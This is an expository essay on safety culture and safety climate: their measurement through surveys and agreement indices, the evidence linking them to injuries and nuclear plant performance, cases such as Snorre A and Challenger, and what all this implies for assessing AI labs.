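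The proposal treats safety culture as one of the parts of a company that change slowly, so it suits deep assessments at intervals, while auditors review new releases and serious incidents as they happen. That is plausible for a nuclear plant with a stable workforce. But at a lab that doubles its staff in a year, an auditor who interviewed every employee in January would have met at most half of the workforce a year later. Under the proposal, findings should lapse when their key assumptions no longer hold. Rapid hiring or a change of chief executive could also be a reason for a safety culture rating to lapse.

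A high rating could also reduce scrutiny. Hudson approved of regulators who audit companies less often when they think the companies' safety cultures are advanced. This saves effort if the ratings are right. But he also warned that managers tend to relax after success, so a lab that had just earned a good rating might get fewer audits when it was most likely to let safety slip.

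## How does safety climate differ from safety culture?

An auditor rating a lab's safety culture will probably start with a staff questionnaire, as most researchers do. Strictly speaking, a questionnaire measures safety climate, which is the staff's shared perception of how important safety is in their workplace at a given time. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether climate is distinct from culture or the same thing studied differently, and the answer affects how much an auditor can infer about a lab's culture from a good score.

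### Zohar's factories

Research on safety climate mostly builds on a 1980 study by Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, published six years before INSAG wrote of a "nuclear safety culture". In *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, Guldenmund (2010) traces the subject back further, to a 1951 paper on a car plant.

Zohar first searched the literature for features that distinguish companies with few accidents from those with many. He turned these into 40 questions, which interviewers asked 400 people at 20 Israeli companies making steel, food, chemicals and textiles. He thought employees pick up cues at work about which behavior leads to which outcome, and act accordingly. For example, a worker who sees a careful colleague passed over for promotion may learn more from that than from a safety poster.

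The answers fell into eight dimensions:

- how important safety training is
- management's attitudes to safety
- how safe conduct affects promotion
- how safe conduct affects social status
- how risky the workplace is
- how the required pace of work affects safety
- the status of the safety officer
- the status of the safety committee.

Zohar found that employees of the same company tended to give similar answers, and that inspectors judged safety programs to be more effective at companies with a better climate. This is some evidence that the answers reflected real differences between companies. But the comparison was with inspectors' judgments rather than accident counts, and an inspector may be impressed by the same things as a worker, such as a busy safety committee.

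Brown and Holmes tried to reproduce the eight dimensions with 425 employees of American companies in 1986 and found only three. Dedobbeleer and Béland tested those three on construction sites in 1991 and found two: management's commitment to safety and workers' involvement in it. Management has been the most persistent theme, appearing in 72 percent of the studies in a review by Rhona Flin and colleagues. Guldenmund warns against simply building the next questionnaire from such themes, because safety climate would then mean whatever the questionnaire measures.

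### The surface of culture, or another view of it?

Researchers usually distinguish climate, which is what people currently perceive, from culture, which is what they take for granted. They study climate by asking people about their perceptions, and culture, which lasts longer, by watching and interviewing people over time. Reiman and Rollenhagen describe climate as the surface features of culture at a given moment. One study that Guldenmund cites found that an organization's culture stays stable for at least five years, while its climate could presumably change in a week.

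If an AI lab delays a launch because of a worrying test result, a survey the following week might show a sharp rise in the share of staff who think managers put safety first. The same staff may still assume they can patch any flaw after release. If that share falls back as the next deadline approaches, the delay changed the climate but probably not the culture.

In his 2000 review, Guldenmund treated climate as the visible expression of culture. He equated climate with the attitudes in the middle layer of his model, and thought the basic assumptions beneath them explained those attitudes. In his example, people at a company consider all written rules futile. A safety survey would pick up their low opinion of safety rules, but managers who responded by rewriting those rules would not be addressing the underlying assumption.

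Daniel Denison, who studies organizations, questioned the distinction between culture and climate in *What is the difference between organizational culture and organizational climate?* (1996). He observed that culture researchers had started using surveys to compare organizations on a set of dimensions. This seemed to contradict the foundations of their own field, and it looked much like earlier research on climate.

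Denison concluded that climate research and culture research interpret the same phenomena differently. As Guldenmund recounts the argument, climate researchers study an organization's situation and how it affects members, usually because they want to improve it, while culture researchers want to understand how the situation came about. Guldenmund had not read Denison when he wrote his 2000 review. By 2007 he had moved closer to Denison's view, calling climate and culture different approaches to determining how important safety is in an organization.

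The two positions lead to different conclusions when an auditor's survey and interviews disagree. If climate is only the surface, both results can be right, because a lab can have a good climate and a poor culture at the same time. If climate and culture are two views of one thing, the auditor needs to find out what the survey or the interviews missed. The second position seems more useful, since the auditor can't dismiss the disagreement by saying that the survey measured climate and the interviews measured culture. But it doesn't make surveys better at finding assumptions. In his 2007 paper, Guldenmund judged that questionnaires had not been very successful at this, and that their results mostly amounted to an overall verdict on management.

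According to *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research* (Bergman and Payne, 2018), what safety engineers call safety culture matches what organizational scientists call safety climate. So when a lab announces the results of a "safety culture survey", it has most likely measured its safety climate.

Researchers also disagree about whether safety climate includes personal attitudes. Guldenmund equated the two, whereas Griffin and Curcuruto, in a review of the field, separate them. The statement "I would stop a test that looked unsafe" describes the person answering, while "People here stop tests that look unsafe" describes the workplace. By Griffin and Curcuruto's definition, a lab has a bad safety climate if its employees agree with the first statement but disagree with the second, even though they are careful themselves.

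### Why a climate has to be shared

In 1973 the psychologist Robert Guion asked whether climate is an attribute of organizations or of the people in them. He suggested having everyone answer yes or no to a set of statements. Nearly everyone should give the same answer to a statement that describes the organization, so if answers vary widely, the survey has probably collected facts about individuals. Later definitions address this problem by making agreement part of the concept. For example, Beus and colleagues (2019) define safety climate as employees' shared perceptions of the importance and priority of workplace safety.

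Researchers therefore need to check that people agree before they report an average. A common measure is the agreement index r_wg, which compares the spread of the actual answers with the spread to expect if everyone answered at random:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the answers. To calculate it, a researcher squares each answer's distance from the mean, adds up the squares and divides by one less than the number of people. The variance of random answers, σ², is (A² − 1)/12 for a question with A equally likely options, or 2 for a five-point scale. An index of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the answers vary as much as random ones would. By custom, researchers want at least 0.70 before they treat the average as a property of the group.

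Suppose ten people at a small lab rate the statement "Managers here delay work when a safety test looks bad" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average could be 3 in several ways:

| Answers | Mean | s² | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten answer 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Two answer 2, six answer 3, two answer 4 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Five answer 2, five answer 4 | 3 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| Five answer 1, five answer 5 | 3 | 4.44 | Below 0 |

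In the third row, nobody at the lab gave the average answer. The index is 1 − 1.11/2, or 0.44, so the lab has no shared climate on this question.

Suppose the five who answered 2 work on one team and the five who answered 4 work on another. The index is 1 within each team, so each team has a climate even though the lab as a whole does not. A director who saw only the average would think everyone was lukewarm. If instead both answers are common in both teams, neither team has a climate. The index for the whole lab is 0.44 either way, so the researcher has to calculate it for each team or use a statistic that measures how much of the variation lies between teams.

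Climate can differ between groups in the same organization. Jones and James (1979) studied enlisted sailors on US Navy ships and concluded that averaging their answers was justified for a division, such as navigation or radio communication, but not for a department or a whole ship. In *Multilevel model of safety climate* (2005), Zohar and Luria found that work groups' climates broadly followed their organization's but still differed meaningfully within it, and they attributed the differences to supervisors. In their data, the organization's climate affected how safely people behaved only through the climate of their own group.

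The index can overstate agreement on questions about one's boss, because it is calculated as if people who answer at random use the whole scale. Employees may avoid the bottom two options out of politeness or caution. If they then choose at random among 3, 4 and 5, the variance of their answers will be about 0.67. The index will also be about 0.67, which is almost enough to pass even though the employees share only a reluctance to criticize.

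High agreement doesn't necessarily mean the safety climate is good, either. If all ten people answer 1, the index is also 1, but they all think managers ignore bad test results.

### Two surveys at the FAA

The FAA's safety office, whose staff certify aircraft, pilots and airlines, surveyed its employees in 2022 and 2023. The National Academies describe both attempts in enough detail to show what such surveys are useful for.

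In 2022 the office used the Organizational Culture Inventory, a commercial questionnaire about how people think they have to behave to fit in. It sorts 12 sets of norms into three groups: constructive, passive/defensive and aggressive/defensive. Thirty percent of staff responded, and by their account the office was more passive and less constructive than its senior managers wanted. Some found the questionnaire long and couldn't see how it related to their work. It also wasn't about safety, so anyone drawing conclusions about safety had to guess how a passive office would treat a hazard. The FAA had added 13 questions of its own, but ten dealt with reporting problems and only three with flexibility and learning.

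For its 2023 survey, the FAA had its own experts write more than 80 questions, mostly based on the IAEA's ten traits. To encourage people to respond, it gave each employee only 20 of them, chosen at random, two for each trait. Employees finished in less than eight minutes on average. An outside party ran the survey to keep the answers anonymous. The response rate rose to 37 percent, just below the 40 percent typical of US federal employees and far below the 70 percent or more that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets.

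Because the FAA changed the questions, nobody can use the two surveys to tell whether its climate improved. The low response rate also weakens the conclusion officials drew from the second survey, that staff felt free to speak up. Suppose 80 percent of respondents said so. With a response rate of 37 percent, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 30 to 93 percent, depending on how the others would have answered. With a response rate of 70 percent, the range would be 56 to 86 percent.

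The extremes are unlikely, since many people ignore surveys simply because they are busy. The mix of managers and frontline staff among the respondents matched the workforce, so rank probably didn't skew the result. Nervousness still could have.

The shorter questionnaire could not show whether small teams had climates of their own. At the 2023 response rate, a team of ten would have had about four respondents. Since each of them saw at most a quarter of the questions, a typical question would have had about one answer from that team, too few to calculate agreement. The design could still give a fair picture of the respondents as a whole.

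The National Academies regard the numbers as the least important part of assessing a culture and think a survey is mainly useful for starting conversations. In the 2023 results, for example, staff wanted leaders to explain the reasons for their decisions better. An assessor could pick a recent decision and ask the people it affected what they had heard about it.

### Reading an AI lab's survey

Suppose all 2,000 employees of an AI lab answer a survey, and the lab reports that 85 percent feel free to raise safety concerns. The 100 employees who run the dangerous tests could all have said they did not feel free, as long as about nine in ten of the others said they did. Many of the others may sell subscriptions or recruit engineers, and seldom have a safety concern to raise. The lab would do better to publish separate results for the teams that handle the hazards, though in a very small team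 this could reveal who said what.

The date of a survey also matters. In September 2026, a few weeks before his disputed dismissal, Korbak praised OpenAI for letting him criticize it, and he would presumably have rated it highly for openness at the time. If a survey that month had found his colleagues equally positive and one in October had not, both could have been accurate, but they would not have shown whether the company had changed or staff had learned something about it that was already true.

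This sensitivity is also the best reason to run such surveys. A lab that asked its staff the same few questions every quarter could notice a drop in one team's scores and send someone to ask why, long before an observational study of its culture would be finished.

A survey is least useful when everyone makes the same mistake. If all the engineers at a lab sincerely report that managers put safety first, the survey will show a high score and full agreement, even if they all wrongly assume that the sandbox is offline. Reiman and Rollenhagen warn that a culture can become so uniform that its members no longer see its weaknesses, and, as Schein objected, whoever writes a questionnaire may not know to ask about them. An observer might learn more by watching how colleagues react when an engineer asks for an extra day to check that the sandbox is offline.

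## Do culture and climate predict accidents?

The evidence that safety climate predicts injuries is moderately good. The evidence that safety culture predicts major accidents is weak, and correlational studies can't show whether changing a culture prevents them. People who cite this research often fail to distinguish these three claims.

### Injuries

Three meta-analyses published between 2006 and 2010 average the results of many studies of safety climate and injuries. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1. At −1, injuries would fall in a straight line as the climate score rises, and at 0 the two would have no linear relationship.

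Sharon Clarke's *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance* (2006) distinguished studies that counted accidents before the climate survey from those that counted them afterwards. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) drew on 90 published studies of accidents and safe behavior. Of all the factors it examined, including personality and safety knowledge, a group's shared safety climate had the strongest link to accidents and injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined whether injuries might also change the climate.

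| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Studies or samples | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Climate and earlier accidents | 25 | −0.22 |
| Clarke | Climate and later accidents | 6 | −0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | Group climate and accidents or injuries, whichever came first | 6 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Group climate and earlier injuries | 10 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Group climate and later injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
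| Beus and colleagues | One person's view of the climate and earlier injuries | 32 | −0.16 |

The figures for Clarke and for Christian's six studies come from the summary in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). Beus and colleagues give Clarke's −0.35 as −0.33. All the averages are adjusted for imprecise measurement, which makes them slightly stronger than the raw correlations.

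Clarke treated the studies of earlier accidents as a weaker test of whether climate affects accidents. Beus and colleagues argued that these studies instead test whether accidents affect climate. If a colleague breaks an arm in March, staff may well say in a June survey that managers neglect safety. The results suggest that injuries predict climate about as well as climate predicts injuries, and each could affect the other. So a low score may partly reflect an accident that the director already knows about.

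Self-report is another problem, because in many of the studies that Christian and colleagues used, the same employees rated the climate and reported their own accidents or behavior, often in one questionnaire. As in DORA's surveys of software teams, people's general feelings about their workplace may influence both sets of answers. Christian and colleagues found that safety knowledge correlated 0.61 with safe behavior but only −0.11 with accidents and injuries, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. Perhaps knowledge makes people behave more safely in ways that rarely prevent an accident, or perhaps people who think they know a lot about safety also tend to describe themselves as careful.

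Some safety climate surveys also ask how dangerous the work is. Beus and colleagues considered such questions a contaminant in the measure of climate, because a job like roofing is dangerous however much managers care about safety. Including these questions made the link between earlier injuries and climate look stronger.

Unreported injuries may have the opposite effect. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. If workers hide more injuries where the climate is bad, the true relationship between climate and injuries is stronger than the published one.

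The best evidence comes from studies that measure climate first and count injuries later, but their results are mixed. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which safe behavior predicted the next year's accident rate but climate did not. Beus and colleagues found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Staff's perception of managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries more consistently than other parts of climate did, with an average correlation of −0.30 across ten samples.

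Overall, climate probably does help to predict injuries, but only slightly.

### What a correlation of −0.24 means for one company

The square of −0.24 is about 0.06, so a linear relationship with climate scores accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in injuries between groups.

If someone picked two companies at random, the one with the better climate would have the lower injury rate about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. With Christian and colleagues' larger figure of −0.39, this would rise to about 63 percent. Both estimates assume that climate and injury rates follow a bell curve across companies, which is a generous assumption for injuries because many small groups have none.

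A regulator with 500 companies to inspect and time to visit 50 could make good use of odds like these. They are much less useful to the director of a single company, because her company's score narrows the range of injury rates she should expect by only about 3 percent.

She also can't be sure that the average applies to her industry. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries varies by setting, and lies between −0.65 and 0.18 in 95 percent of them. In some workplaces, a better climate might go with slightly more injuries.

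### Nuclear plants

The accidents people fear from AI would be rare and severe and would mostly harm outsiders, so they resemble a reactor accident more than a worker's broken arm. Reiman and Rollenhagen describe an unresolved debate about whether an organization needs the same kind of culture to prevent both kinds of accident. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a review panel reported apparent complacency about serious process risks at all five of the company's US refineries, although each had its own culture.

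Morrow and colleagues carried out one of the few large studies of a high-hazard industry. Two of the researchers worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and one for the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In summer 2010 they surveyed about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 sites, covering 97 percent of operating US nuclear plants. They used 2,876 responses, an average of 46 per site, and compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table shows seven of these measures, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

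| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings about how the site identifies and fixes problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| How closely the regulator was supervising the site | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
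| Injury rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were significant and 21 were negative, so chance is a poor explanation. But each estimate is imprecise because there were only 63 sites. The correlation of −0.27 for shutdowns in 2011, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.02 to −0.49.

Injuries were the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. Morrow and colleagues suggested that a plant's injury rate is less relevant to its safety culture than the other measures. However, the 2011 figure of −0.25 just missed significance and is almost the same as the average that Beus and colleagues found. The 2010 figure of zero is better support for Morrow and colleagues' view.

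Some of the other measures depend on inspectors' opinions of a site's culture. Inspectors link a finding to a weakness such as poor problem-solving when they think it reveals something wider about the site. When those findings match the survey, the inspectors and the people surveyed are agreeing about the culture. The emergency shutdowns are more convincing, because counting them doesn't require a judgment about culture.

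The 2010 figures also include events from before the survey, and those events may have influenced how staff answered. The 2011 figures avoid this problem, but persistent poor management could cause both a low score one year and more shutdowns the next. The correlations don't adjust for each plant's earlier performance.

One result could help anyone writing a survey for an AI lab. Nearly everyone strongly agreed with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and those answers had little connection with performance. Answers about whether staff saw a questioning attitude around them were more informative. Where staff saw less of it, they took more concerns to the regulator (correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011). Morrow and colleagues suggest that these staff may have lost confidence in their plant's own procedures for handling problems.

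Still, nothing in the table is a major accident, and an emergency shutdown often means a safety system worked. The study gives fair evidence that safety culture is linked to warning signs, but it does not link those signs to disasters.

### The Snorre A blowout

In 2004, the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well on Snorre A, a platform in the North Sea, while preparing to reuse an old well's slot for a new well. Gas engulfed the platform, but the crew regained control.

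Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture the year before. Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared their results with two investigations of the blowout and found that the survey results were largely favorable, whereas the investigators described serious weaknesses.

This mismatch is evidence against relying on surveys to warn of accidents, but it comes from only one platform and has several possible explanations. The survey may have missed the weaknesses, or the culture may have worsened between the survey and the blowout. The investigators may also have judged the culture more harshly because they knew about the blowout.

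*Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) traces the near-disaster to "a culture of business performance optimization". That may be right, but such a culture is not unusual in the oil industry. To tell whether it made a blowout more likely, researchers would need to know how many platforms had the same culture and no blowout.

The chairman of Japan's inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster gave an even broader explanation, quoted by Reiman and Rollenhagen. He blamed "ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", including obedience and a reluctance to question authority, and thought other Japanese people might have done no better. But the Onagawa plant, also in Japan, survived the same tsunami.

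*Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum regulation, also warns that investigators who blame "HSE culture" (health, safety and environment) may stop looking for other causes. It adds that blaming poor culture for broken rules may have encouraged companies to focus on enforcing the rules.

Measuring culture at many sites and then waiting for major accidents would take far too long to show whether culture predicts them. Suppose a typical site has one major accident per 1,000 years of operation, and the half of sites with worse culture have twice as many as the half with better culture. Researchers would need about 70 accidents for a good chance of detecting the difference, and 63 sites would take more than a thousand years to have that many.

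The claim that culture predicts major accidents is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. That evidence comes mainly from accident investigations, which hindsight can distort, and from milder events that may or may not lead to disasters.

### Does improving a culture prevent accidents?

Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), writing for managers of nuclear sites, cite the work of Beus, Christian and Morrow as evidence that "as safety culture improves, so does safety performance". This claim goes further than the studies, which mostly compared different groups or sites and didn't follow what happened when one improved its culture. Morrow and colleagues warned that their correlations could not establish cause and effect.

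In 2010, answers about the quality of training had the strongest correlation with emergency shutdowns of any part of the survey, at −0.46. A manager might have concluded that better training would prevent shutdowns, but the same answers had a correlation of only −0.09 with shutdowns in 2011. Better training may still help, but the 2010 correlation was a poor reason to expect it to.

Managers can also improve the climate score without making the work much safer. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (Cooper and Phillips, 2004) surveyed employees at a packaging manufacturer at the start of a safety program and again a year later, and found that changes in climate scores didn't necessarily match changes in how safely people worked.

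The studies of climate and culture scores support this claim the least of the three. Testing it properly would take trials that compare sites where managers try to change the culture with similar sites where they don't.

### What this evidence can tell an AI lab

All three meta-analyses came out before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, and Morrow and colleagues studied only nuclear plants. Of the workplaces in Christian and colleagues' meta-analysis, university laboratories are perhaps the most like AI labs. The 2008 study of these laboratories surveyed 920 people, from faculty to janitors. The survey covered safety climate and respondents' own voluntary efforts to support safety, so it doesn't show whether labs with a better climate had fewer accidents.

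Comparing whole AI companies would not work, because there are too few of them. With five labs, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the largest average correlation in the meta-analyses.

Researchers could compare teams instead. They would need about 130 teams for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as small as −0.24, so several labs would probably have to take part. Serious incidents are rare and a clean record proves little, so researchers would have to count smaller failures, such as an agent reaching a website that its sandbox should have blocked. These counts should come from automatic logs rather than staff reports, since an open team may report more of its failures than a frightened one. Researchers would also have to survey the teams before the failures happened and account for how dangerous each team's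 work is. Otherwise the team that tests the most capable agents might seem to have the worst culture only because its work is more dangerous.

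## Does an organization have a culture, or is it one?

To correlate nuclear plants' culture scores with emergency shutdowns, Morrow and colleagues had to treat culture as one feature of a plant among others, like its age or budget. Many sociologists and anthropologists think this is the wrong way to understand culture. They would say the budget, meetings and shutdowns are all part of the plant's culture, because people there act on what these things mean to them.

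Smircich set out this disagreement in *Concepts of culture and organizational analysis* (1983), three years before Chernobyl. She found five themes in research on culture and organizations. In two of them, researchers treated culture as a variable. Comparative management researchers asked how national cultures affect companies, and corporate culture researchers asked which values and rituals make a company perform well. In the other three themes, on cognition, symbolism and unconscious processes, researchers used culture as a way of seeing the whole organization, much as others had pictured organizations as machines or organisms.

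People now call the two answers the functionalist and interpretive views. In the functionalist view, an organization has a culture that managers can measure and change. The interpretive view holds that an organization is a culture, and that outsiders can understand it only through the meanings its members give to events.

Suppose an AI lab starts paying testers a bonus for each dangerous behavior they find in a model. A functionalist would check whether the testers report more. An interpretive researcher would ask what staff think the bonus means. Staff might see it as a sign that managers want bad news, or decide that testers now profit from delaying everyone else's work. In the second case, colleagues may stop telling testers where to look, and the bonus would then reduce reporting.

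Smircich argued that people can judge what the concept of culture is good for only by considering a researcher's purposes and assumptions. She didn't choose between the view that an organization has a culture and the view that it is one.

### Reason's case for starting with practices

Reason sided with the functionalists. He borrowed an argument from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher on national and organizational cultures. Hofstede thought managers can hardly ever change adults' values as intended but can change their practices, because practices depend on structures and systems that managers control. Reason added that people who keep acting in a certain way tend to start thinking that way too.

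For example, a lab might require every engineer who builds a sandbox to have a colleague try to break out of it before a test. One engineer resents the rule at first. In the third month, her colleague finds an open internet connection she had missed. After a year, she feels uneasy about running a test in an unchecked sandbox, and newcomers assume the lab has always done these checks. Schein thought assumptions form this way, except that here a manager started the process on purpose.

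The National Academies wrote that Reason was concerned more with what a culture "has" and "does" than with what it "is". Regulators have followed him in their lists of traits. Reiman and Rollenhagen also find that most models of safety culture are closer to the functionalist view.

The weak point is the step from what people do to what they believe. If the colleague had checked 200 sandboxes without finding anything, the same practice might have led both engineers to believe instead that the check was a formality.

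### How Challenger's engineers came to accept damage

The Challenger engineers learned such a lesson while doing their checks conscientiously. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber rings, a main one and a backup. The designers expected hot gas would never damage either. But after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the main rings by 0.053 inches.

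They investigated, as the rules required. In a test, a ring with a cut 0.095 inches deep still sealed. They concluded that the joint had a safety margin, recorded the risk as acceptable, and kept flying. When they later found similar damage, it was within the range they had already accepted. By 1985, gas had burned through a main ring in one joint and damaged the backup, and they found reasons to accept this as well.

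Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a repeated sequence in which engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, analyzed it, officially accepted the risk and launched. She called this the normalization of deviance. In her account "no rules were violated", and the meaning of acceptable damage changed in the formal reviews.

The temperature at launch was 36°F (about 2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch. In a teleconference the night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, worried that cold rubber would seal too slowly. They couldn't quantify the danger, and they had also seen damage after a warm launch. Vaughan argues that NASA's engineering culture demanded quantitative evidence, so the engineers' worry seemed like a weak argument by standards they had accepted themselves.

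This is a serious problem for Reason's approach. If NASA had added another review, staff would probably have normalized the damage in that review too. A functionalist could answer that NASA needed a different practice, such as a rule, set in advance, to ground the fleet after any O-ring damage. That might have worked, provided nobody could waive the rule.

Vaughan's idea is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Engineers often learn from tests that something they feared is harmless, and they are usually right. One way to tell this learning from normalization is to ask whether the engineers can explain why damage stops where it does, or know only that it hasn't destroyed anything yet. At NASA, the damage kept exceeding what engineers expected, which suggested that they didn't understand it.

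### The objection from power

The people in the teleconference did not have equal say. According to the presidential commission, Thiokol first recommended against launching. Managers at NASA, one of Thiokol's most important customers, objected, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. A senior manager then told the company's vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote.

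Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsafe at any AUC* that pressure at both NASA and Thiokol kept the engineers' warnings from controlling the decision to launch Challenger. They cite an account co-written by Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who opposed the launch. They treat the case as evidence that dissenters need the ability to affect decisions as well as permission to speak.

Sociologists had already made this objection to safety culture in general. Susan Silbey (2009) argued that researchers and managers often reduce safety culture to the attitudes of individuals, frequently those with the least authority, and neglect unequal power and conflicts between legitimate interests. Stian Antonsen (2009) criticized researchers for treating organizations as more harmonious than they are.

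The objection changes what counts as evidence of a good safety culture. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that where managers aren't committed to safety, disobedience and whistleblowing may be signs of a good safety culture within a group of staff. An assessor who equated a strong culture with agreement would count these signs against the organization. Reiman and Rollenhagen also cite growing evidence that diversity and even conflict can contribute to safety.

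Power explains the night of the teleconference better than Vaughan's account does, but it explains less about the years before. From 1981 to 1985, the engineers who worked on the joints themselves recommended accepting the damage, so managers mostly didn't have to overrule them. Both explanations seem necessary, because the earlier decisions made a launch look defensible and the hierarchy determined whose doubts counted on the last night.

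### Attempts to combine the views

Guldenmund proposed in 2007 that structure, culture and processes are three forces that act on people at work, and that the strength of each depends on the other two. For example, a lab's structure could give testers the formal right to stop a launch, but that right would achieve little if colleagues regarded anyone who used it as disloyal, or if test results reached the testers only after the launch meeting. Antonsen similarly reserved the word "culture" for the informal frames of reference through which people interpret events, and counted formal arrangements as structure.

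Edwards, Davey and Armstrong (2013) used a similar combination in their definition. They described safety culture as shared assumptions, beliefs, values and attitudes that interact with an organization's structures and wider setting to produce observable practices.

According to Reiman and Rollenhagen, this middle position is becoming more popular. Researchers who take it can study culture as one part of a larger system while accepting that it differs from the other parts, because people interpret those parts through their culture. Reiman and Rollenhagen also warn against taking interpretation too far, because hazards are real however people describe them. For example, rubber seals badly when it is cold, even if a review has concluded otherwise.

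The combined models are sensible but hard to test, because if structure, culture and processes all influence each other, almost any result fits. They give an investigator a good list of places to look, but they don't show which of the three a manager should change first.

### A test in Dutch companies

Reason's claim needs evidence from organizations that deliberately changed their practices. Andrew Hale and colleagues (2010) conducted one of the larger evaluations, which followed safety projects supported by the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. Branch and Olson (2011), in *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, describe it as a before-and-after study of 17 projects in 29 companies. The evaluators recorded how each company managed safety and how many accidents it had.

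Three things distinguished the successful projects: managers talked with employees about how to work safely, top management supported the project, and its coordinator was charismatic, creative and persistent.

A maker of reinforced concrete parts did particularly well. It gave workers and their immediate supervisors a much larger role in finding hazards, reporting them and deciding how to remove them. It also held workshops to change how people perceived risks. The evaluators had injury figures for the three years before the project began and the four years after. Injuries fell, and both safety climate and observed behavior improved. All these changes were highly statistically significant.

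A forklift manufacturer tried many of the same measures. Its injuries also fell, but mostly before the main measures began. Anyone who compared only the first and last years would have credited the project with an improvement it probably didn't cause.

The concrete company's results give some support to Reason's view, since much of what the company changed was who did what. But its workshops also addressed beliefs directly, so nobody can tell whether beliefs followed practices or the reverse. Branch and Olson also note that the projects' goal was to reduce accidents, and that changing culture was only a possible means. An interpretive researcher could also cite the results as support, arguing that the conversations worked because they changed what hazards meant to people.

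If success depends on an unusually persistent coordinator, another company can buy the program, copy the workshops, and still fail. The finding about coordinators may also be partly hindsight. Unless somebody rated the coordinators before the results were known, they could have seemed charismatic because their programs succeeded.

Better tests are hard to arrange. In *What works in safety*, van Kampen, Lammers and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers can almost never randomly assign companies or teams to a program, and they quote Hale's remark that safety measures "do not come in single, neat packages". The 297 Dutch safety practitioners they surveyed reported using an average of 32 of the 48 listed kinds of measure, so a company that starts another one is likely to be running dozens already.

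When van Kampen and colleagues asked these practitioners to pick the three measures that had improved safety most, 56 percent of those who used employee training included it. The practitioners were judging their own work, and only about 12 percent of the people invited took part. Branch and Olson found no simple recipe in the wider research and concluded that attempts to change people or established organizations in a chosen direction are "frequently unsuccessful".

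### Can an AI lab install a safety culture?

A functionalist would say that an organization can build a safety culture with patience and the right practices. Kroll and colleagues wrote their July 2026 paper partly to warn AI developers against this idea. The paper's title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, by replacing "Speed" with "AUC" (area under the curve), a common score for a model's performance. Kroll and colleagues argue that developers mistake good scores for safe systems, and might make the same mistake with culture by treating it as one more component.

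The warning draws on Silbey, who noted that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. An installed component has a specification and a fairly predictable effect, whereas Kroll and colleagues think culture affects which actions people consider possible and legitimate. Culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the organization has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

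In experiments on team decisions, assigning someone to argue the other side had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or the others saw it as a procedural exercise. A lab that adds an official skeptic to every launch meeting could get the same result.

But Kroll and colleagues also describe a program that seems to have worked. Site reliability engineering is the discipline that large technology companies use to keep online services running. One of its tools is the error budget. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9 percent of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once outages have used up those minutes, engineers stop launching new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can often override the limit, but they have to explain the decision in a review afterwards, and the discipline deliberately makes overrides burdensome.

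That looks like a success for functionalism, because a rule helped make delays acceptable. Kroll and colleagues give a more political explanation, in which reliability engineers persuaded leaders to commit themselves before any particular launch was at stake. The two explanations are compatible, but the second adds a condition that a lab could easily miss. A lab that adopted the rule but let executives waive it whenever a launch was important would have a written rule without its leaders' commitment.

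The method also has limits. Outages are frequent enough to count, the company can recover from them, and they cost it money. A catastrophe that mainly harms outsiders may have none of these features. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, pressure has to come from outside, such as from regulation.

### Copying nuclear power

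Organizations copy safety culture models from other industries. The FAA, for example, uses the IAEA's ten traits both to oversee the companies it regulates and to survey its own staff. In the survey by van Kampen and colleagues, use by other organizations and legal requirements were important reasons for choosing a measure.

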